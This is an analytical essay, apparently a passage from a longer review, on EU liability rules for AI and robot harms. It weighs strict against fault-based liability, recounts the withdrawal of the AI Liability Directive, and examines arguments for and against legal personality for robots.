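Under strict liability, Elena would have to prove that the software's ranking injured her, but it would not matter how well the company had chosen its data. Noto La Diega and Bezerra argue that this would increase trust in AI and give companies a strong incentive to follow the safety rules. Their best argument is that it would also cover harm that nobody could foresee.

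They add that the law should be as simple and "code-friendly" as the technology, and that strict liability could provide "near automatic redress". This is too optimistic, because Elena's case would still need medical experts to establish what the delay did to her heart.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objects that a foundation model, a general model that other companies build on, might have a thousand applications, only one of them high-risk. Its provider has little control over most of them. Noto La Diega and Bezerra reply that the provider could defend itself by proving force majeure or a fortuitous event. They also expect such models to become an essential service, whose providers should bear more responsibility.

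The reply creates a problem for their argument. They want strict liability because AI causes harm that nobody can foresee, yet they suggest that companies could still invoke force majeure or a fortuitous event in those cases. If courts accepted an agent's unexpected behaviour as such an event, victims would be no better off than under fault-based liability. To avoid this, the defence would have to be limited to outside events, such as a lightning strike, but they do not say so.

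They also don't settle who would pay if several companies had contributed to the harm. They predict that "virtually all harms will be AI harms" as AI spreads, in which case strict liability for AI would replace fault in most of tort law. They welcome AI as a starting point for harmonising tort law, but they don't explain why a patient injured by a careful surgeon should receive compensation only if the surgeon used AI.

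### The economic case for keeping some fault

Economists ask which rule would give people the best reasons to prevent accidents. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) would make manufacturers liable without fault, whether or not the robot had a defect, but only if the user and the victim were both careful. A careless user would pay for the harm, and a victim who was the only careless party would bear the loss. They call this rule "manufacturer residual liability".

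They keep fault for users because a court can check whether someone skipped maintenance or ignored a warning. It is much harder for a court to decide how much a manufacturer should have spent on making robots safer. If the manufacturer must pay for the remaining accidents, it has a reason to work out the right amount itself.

In their model, expected accident losses are inversely proportional to the manufacturer's spending on research, *r*. If *A* stands for everything else that affects those losses, such as how much people use the robots and how careful they are, the manufacturer's total cost is *r* + *A*/*r*. This is lowest when *r* is the square root of *A*, which is also the best amount for society. With *A* set at 16, and costs in millions of euros, the figures are:

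| Research spending | Expected accident losses | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |

A manufacturer that bears both costs will spend €4 million. If it never had to pay for accidents, it would have no financial reason in this model to spend anything on safety.

Under this rule, careful users pay nothing for accidents, so they may use robots too much. The manufacturer can correct this by charging per kilometre or per operation, but it cannot charge passers-by, who may also take too little account of the risk. Guerra and colleagues therefore call the rule "second-best".

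They also expect manufacturers to build recording devices into robots to prove that users were careless. This would produce more evidence, but the company holding it would gain from blaming the user.

The model supports Noto La Diega's view that whoever controls the software should pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. It also suggests that strict liability for manufacturers should not excuse careless users, a point that Noto La Diega and Bezerra do not discuss. But the model treats all the companies behind a robot as one manufacturer, so it cannot show how to divide liability among them. It also leaves out fully autonomous robots, for which Noto La Diega's case is strongest. The reasoning about research should still apply to them, since they would have no user whose carelessness mattered.

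The model doesn't cover the Tesla death either, because the driver was also the victim. Guerra and colleagues treat that as ordinary product liability.

### Would strict liability deter innovation?

Some critics fear that strict liability would bring a flood of lawsuits that claimants would always win, and that companies would stop developing new products. Noto La Diega and Bezerra reply that strict product liability has existed in the EU for decades and has led to few disputes. Companies would also keep some defences, perhaps including something like the development risk defence.

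The record of product liability is weak evidence here, because a rule that did not require a defect could lead to many more claims.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra have better evidence in the Commission's own impact assessment, which found that greater legal certainty, savings on compliance and higher revenue would outweigh the moderate compliance costs of strict liability. They also cite an estimate that uniform liability rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent, which supports having the same rule everywhere but not any particular rule.

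They suggest that the EU could cap small companies' liability and subsidise their insurance. A cap would make a disaster easier for these companies to afford, but the victims would probably bear any losses above it.

Liability can also change what companies invent. *Punishing Robots*, a review of empirical studies, considers how liability might affect the rate and direction of innovation in robots. In the model by Guerra and colleagues, safer robots become cheaper than dangerous ones because the price includes the expected cost of accidents. A company might therefore launch fewer products but do more research on safety.

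According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, a Green member of the European Parliament remarked that nobody calls a phone charger "innovative" when it explodes at home. The comparison is a good argument against exempting AI from product liability, but a weaker one for going beyond product liability, because a charger that explodes is plainly defective and its producer is already liable.

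### The withdrawal of the proposal

The Commission considered strict liability before making its 2022 proposal. Citizens, consumer groups and academics overwhelmingly supported it, but most of the businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation thought it was disproportionate. The Commission chose the milder proposal and planned to reconsider strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, after five years. Noto La Diega and Bezerra thought five years was too long. They wanted the EU to scrap the proposal and adopt strict liability at once.

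The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In its work programme, it cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, as the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported. The announcement came after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. His criticism may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

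The European Parliament had no common position either. In 2020 it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. In May 2025 its Internal Market Committee called the Commission's much milder proposal "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal. The proposal's withdrawal became official in October 2025. That December the Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge it, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

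Strict liability still had support in July 2025, when Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study its Legal Affairs Committee had requested. In it, Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each. Victims would then know whom to sue, which would solve a problem that Noto La Diega and Bezerra leave open. But people injured by other systems would gain nothing, and Noto La Diega and Bezerra had rejected limiting strict liability to high-risk systems. Bertolini considered the Commission's original proposal worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

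The debate revived in autumn 2026, after incidents involving AI agents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes disagreement over who should be responsible when a system causes harm, including during testing and before its commercial release. Some members of Parliament called on the Commission to revive the AI Liability Directive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the directive in October.

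## Should robots become legal persons?

All these proposals would make a company or a human pay, because robots have no legal personality, meaning they cannot hold legal rights or obligations. Noto La Diega expects this to change.

In a footnote near the start of "Machine Rules", Noto La Diega sets aside the rights and personality of robots, though he calls them increasingly critical issues. But in the pages on liability he writes that recognition is "just a matter of time", and in the conclusion he predicts that the law will have to treat machines as persons once they are "truly intelligent".

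Noto La Diega is predicting this for future machines, not proposing it for the robots of 2016. The prediction is vague because he gives no test for true intelligence, and in another footnote he follows the mathematician Alan Turing in treating the question of whether machines can think as absurd.

### Superintelligence and the end of compulsory work

Noto La Diega did not expect superintelligence within a few years, but was "quite sure" that AI would come, for four reasons. Machines improve far faster than humans do. Large companies and governments are investing heavily. People already depend on machines, and the British, for example, were checking their smartphones fifty times a day. Finally, people are lazy about slow, effortful thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "System 2". They handed arithmetic to calculators, and will want machines clever enough to take over the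 rest of that thinking.

Investment, dependence and laziness explain why people want intelligent machines, but not why anyone will manage to build them. Still, the expectation that they will be built has held up well. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, November 2025) discusses AI systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi divided people who argue about AI into "Singularitarians", who expect superintelligence soon and fear disaster, and "AItheists", who think intelligent machines are impossible. Noto La Diega claims to be a Singularitarian "in a moderate sense", expecting superintelligence but no apocalypse. In this view, machines will outclass humans at every task, so people will no longer have to work to live. Mass unemployment will be "a treat, as opposed to a threat", and people will have time to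 build a fairer society.

The conclusion gives little argument for this optimism, and does not explain who would own the machines or why the owners would share what they produce. The optimism is also hard to reconcile with the prediction about legal personality. If machines gain rights, those rights might include refusing work or being paid for it, and then humans could not count on living off the machines' labour.

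### Humans who become machines

Noto La Diega writes that machines will gain personality "for several reasons" but names only one, which is that "we are becoming machines ourselves". The argument has four steps:

1. Deaf people can already get an artificial ear, and people who lose a limb can get a prosthetic one. Chips will soon be able to replace any human function.
2. Someone born human could therefore end up with artificial parts doing everything that their body once did.
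3. It is hard to draw a clear line between that person and a being that began as a machine but is now fully autonomous.
4. Legislators will then be unable to discriminate on biological grounds, so machines may have rights and obligations too.

Suppose Marta gets an artificial ear at thirty, artificial legs at fifty and, at eighty, chips that take over from her failing brain. It would be deeply wrong to declare her someone's property after any of these operations. If she keeps her rights, then rights cannot depend on being made of flesh and blood, and it seems unfair to deny them to a robot just because it never had a biological body.

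One reply is that the law can draw a clear line even where the boundary is blurred. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes mature, but Italian law gives people the capacity to act for themselves at eighteen. Legislators could likewise give rights to everyone born human, including Marta, and to no machine. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, as the age of eighteen is. The comparison is not perfect, because a seventeen-year-old only has to wait to gain that capacity, while a machine could never gain rights under this rule.

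A more serious problem is that biology does not determine who has legal personality even now, since companies have it without having bodies. The argument needs a property that Marta shares with the robot and that explains why she has rights. Noto La Diega suggests autonomy, but a newborn baby has rights and very little autonomy. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, points out that children and people with severe mental illness keep their legal personality whatever their abilities. He says the usual reasons for giving it to humans are their dignity, consciousness and capacity to suffer.

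Sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, would be a better criterion than autonomy. It also keeps the most persuasive part of the argument. If Marta can still suffer when her brain is artificial, then artificial materials don't prevent suffering, and a robot that suffers has a claim to protection too. But this assumes that Marta would still feel things after the last operation, which anyone who thinks only living brains can feel would deny.

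It would also be hard to know which machines are sentient. People are poor judges of this. In *Robot as Legal Person* (2021), Avila Negri gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Some owners name it, talk to it and feel bad when it gets stuck under the sofa.

Even a sentient robot would not necessarily have obligations. A dog can suffer, but nobody thinks it should pay for the damage it causes. Bertolini and Episcopo argue in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022) that the threat of a sanction can influence only a being that is aware of its own existence, has preferences and can act on them. Noto La Diega treats rights and obligations as both following from personality, but a machine might qualify for one without the other.

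### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017, soon after "Machine Rules" appeared, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving robots a legal status in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also mentioned a register of robots, insurance and compensation funds. But the phrase "electronic persons" "immediately raised alarms", according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personality for AI.

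Noto La Diega had probably predicted a different kind of personality from the one Parliament suggested. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between persons the law creates, such as companies, and those it recognises, such as humans, who exist whether or not anyone registers them. If the argument about Marta works, robots belong with humans, whereas an electronic person whose purpose is to pay damages sounds more like a company.

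Pagallo complains that the resolution did not make clear whether it meant full personality or only accountability in contracts and business, a distinction he thinks essential. Slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons, yet they could do some business with a *peculium*, money or property that the head of the household granted them. A legal system could similarly let robots act in business without giving them constitutional rights. Pagallo would rule out full personality for the foreseeable future, but he would take the narrower kind of accountability seriously and try it out in special test zones like those Japan has set up for robots.

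In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot. This reminded Pagallo of the emperor Caligula, who planned to make his horse a senator. A government can declare almost anything a person, even when doing so is a bad idea.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission in April 2018 opposing electronic personality. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that neither existing model of legal personality suited robots. Treating robots like humans would give them human rights, while treating them like companies would assume that humans directed and represented them.

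The Commission's expert group on liability rejected legal personality for robots in 2019, reasoning that the law could attribute the harm machines cause to existing people and organisations. Parliament came round to this view in October 2020, in the resolution that called for strict liability. It reasoned that such harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. The law has not changed on this point since, and Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, notes that the EU treats even the most advanced AI systems as products.

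The expert group's answer also weakens the link that "Machine Rules" draws between autonomy and personality. Autonomous decisions make it harder to trace harm to a human, but the law doesn't always require a human to have controlled what happened. Bertolini and Episcopo give the example of employers, who must pay for harm their employees cause even though employees decide far more for themselves than machines do. By the same reasoning, a company can be held liable for a delivery robot as it can for a human courier.

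### What would a robot pay with?

Someone entitled to compensation from a robot can collect no more than the robot owns. Suppose a delivery robot is a legal person with €50,000 in its account, and it injures two pedestrians who are entitled to €40,000 each. The one who collects first gets the full amount, and the other gets €10,000. If nobody else is liable, the second pedestrian loses €30,000, even if the company that sent the robot out could easily afford to pay it.

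The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant called this kind of robot a "liability shield". As Pagallo recounts, they feared that people would use robots to protect themselves from claims, and that a robot with an empty account could go on violating rights without consequences. The threat of prison, traditionally used against dishonest debtors, would do little to deter it.

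Bertolini and Episcopo point out that the money in the account would usually come from a human or company behind the robot, often the same one that would pay under existing law. The robot might instead earn its own money, but then its customers would be paying for the accidents. At ten cents a delivery, it would also need 500,000 deliveries to build up €50,000. Compulsory insurance could raise the same money without making the robot a person, and could pay claims in full from the first delivery.

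A dedicated fund does not require legal personality either. Pagallo imagines a "digital peculium" built into a driverless car, as a counterpart to the public funds that now help victims of road accidents. If the manufacturer or operator remained liable for anything the fund could not cover, victims would be well protected, but it would be hard to see what legal personality added.

### The best case for personality

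Supporters of legal personality for robots have a better case when they argue that it would be useful than when they claim that autonomy makes it unavoidable. Bertolini and Episcopo find nothing in the nature of present machines that requires the law to treat them as persons. But they think legislators could still have practical reasons to grant personality, as they did with companies. They suggest that personality might suit software that trades on capital markets. Registering the software as a person could show what it was allowed to do and whom it represented.

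They therefore consider Parliament's rejection in 2020 too sweeping. A lawyer could describe everything a company does as a bundle of contracts between humans, but company law is simpler and so still worth having. Legal personhood for some machines might be worth having for the same reason. If five firms contributed to a robot and each blames the others, a victim might well prefer to sue one registered robot with plenty of money.

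This is a good argument for having a single defendant with guaranteed funds, though making one operator strictly liable would achieve that too. The company model also has problems, which Avila Negri accuses its supporters of ignoring. Legal personality for particular machines may be useful where it simplifies transactions, but it is unlikely to be the best way to compensate an injured person.

Alexander and colleagues make a more ambitious case. They accept that the law can probably manage today's disputes while treating AI as an object, but expect this approach to become incoherent as some systems grow more intelligent, autonomous and human-like. People get attached to their robot companions and may want to marry them, leave them an inheritance or set them free, none of which is possible with an object. Courts that tried to accommodate such wishes case by case could create contradictory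 rules, and different countries might adopt different approaches.

Some of the examples are stronger than others. Someone who wants to provide for a robot could leave money to a friend on condition that the friend maintains it. Setting a robot free is harder to deal with, because it might injure someone when nobody owns it. A legislator would have to forbid owners from freeing robots, keep them liable for robots they no longer controlled, or make the robot itself liable.

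The moral case for legal personality is that if a machine could suffer and had interests of its own, treating it as property would be a serious wrong, even if the existing rules worked smoothly for everyone else. In a 1992 article that Pagallo discusses, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum argued that nobody can rule out personality for AI on conceptual grounds alone. Pagallo accepts this point but replied in 2018 that the machines of the time were not conscious and could not suffer.

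Pizzetti proposes an intermediate legal status for advanced AI, "legal agentivity", which would recognise that a machine can act in legal transactions but reserve human dignity for humans. His precedent is biomedicine, which has led legal systems to give limited protection before birth and after death without treating an embryo or a corpse as a full person. Bertolini and Episcopo think a category between subjects and objects makes no sense, because an entity either can hold rights or cannot. But they would accept a person with only a few narrowly defined rights, so much of the disagreement is about labels. Still, Pizzetti's precedent suggests that the law can grant something less than full personality when technology blurs the boundary between persons and things.

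### Personality as make-up

Noto La Diega was much less welcoming in a later paper, written for a conference in Doha in February 2018. *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Noto La Diega, 2018) argues for a ban on weapons that choose and attack their targets without human control. It dismisses attempts to program ethics into such weapons as a "marketing ruse" to make them acceptable to the public.

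Noto La Diega sees electronic personality and Sophia's citizenship as part of the same strategy to make people accept machines replacing humans. Noto La Diega compares it to Luigi Pirandello's old woman who wears heavy make-up to look young, and also warns that people may one day think it appropriate to imprison a machine for breaking the law, when the difficult question is whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should answer for what it did.

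In 2016 Noto La Diega predicted what the law would have to do about truly intelligent machines. In 2018, in a strikingly different tone, they attacked the use of legal personality to promote existing machines. These views are consistent, so the change of tone does not prove a change of mind. Dent-Spargo (2019), in *Deploying "good killer robots"*, reports a later seminar at the University of Hull in which Noto La Diega concluded that it was "not yet possible" to develop moral machines, which does not rule out developing them later.

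Two arguments in the 2018 paper are harder to reconcile with the prediction. Noto La Diega calls ethics "intrinsically human" and considers the claim that machines feel or desire untenable, remarking that IBM's Watson did not celebrate when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If this difference is permanent, a line does separate Marta from the robot. The paper also relies on the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who separated law from morality. For Kelsen, as Pizzetti explains, even a human's legal personality is only a name for a set of rights and duties assigned by law. On that view, legislators could make a robot a legal person whenever they liked, but no quality of the robot, including its intelligence, would oblige them to.
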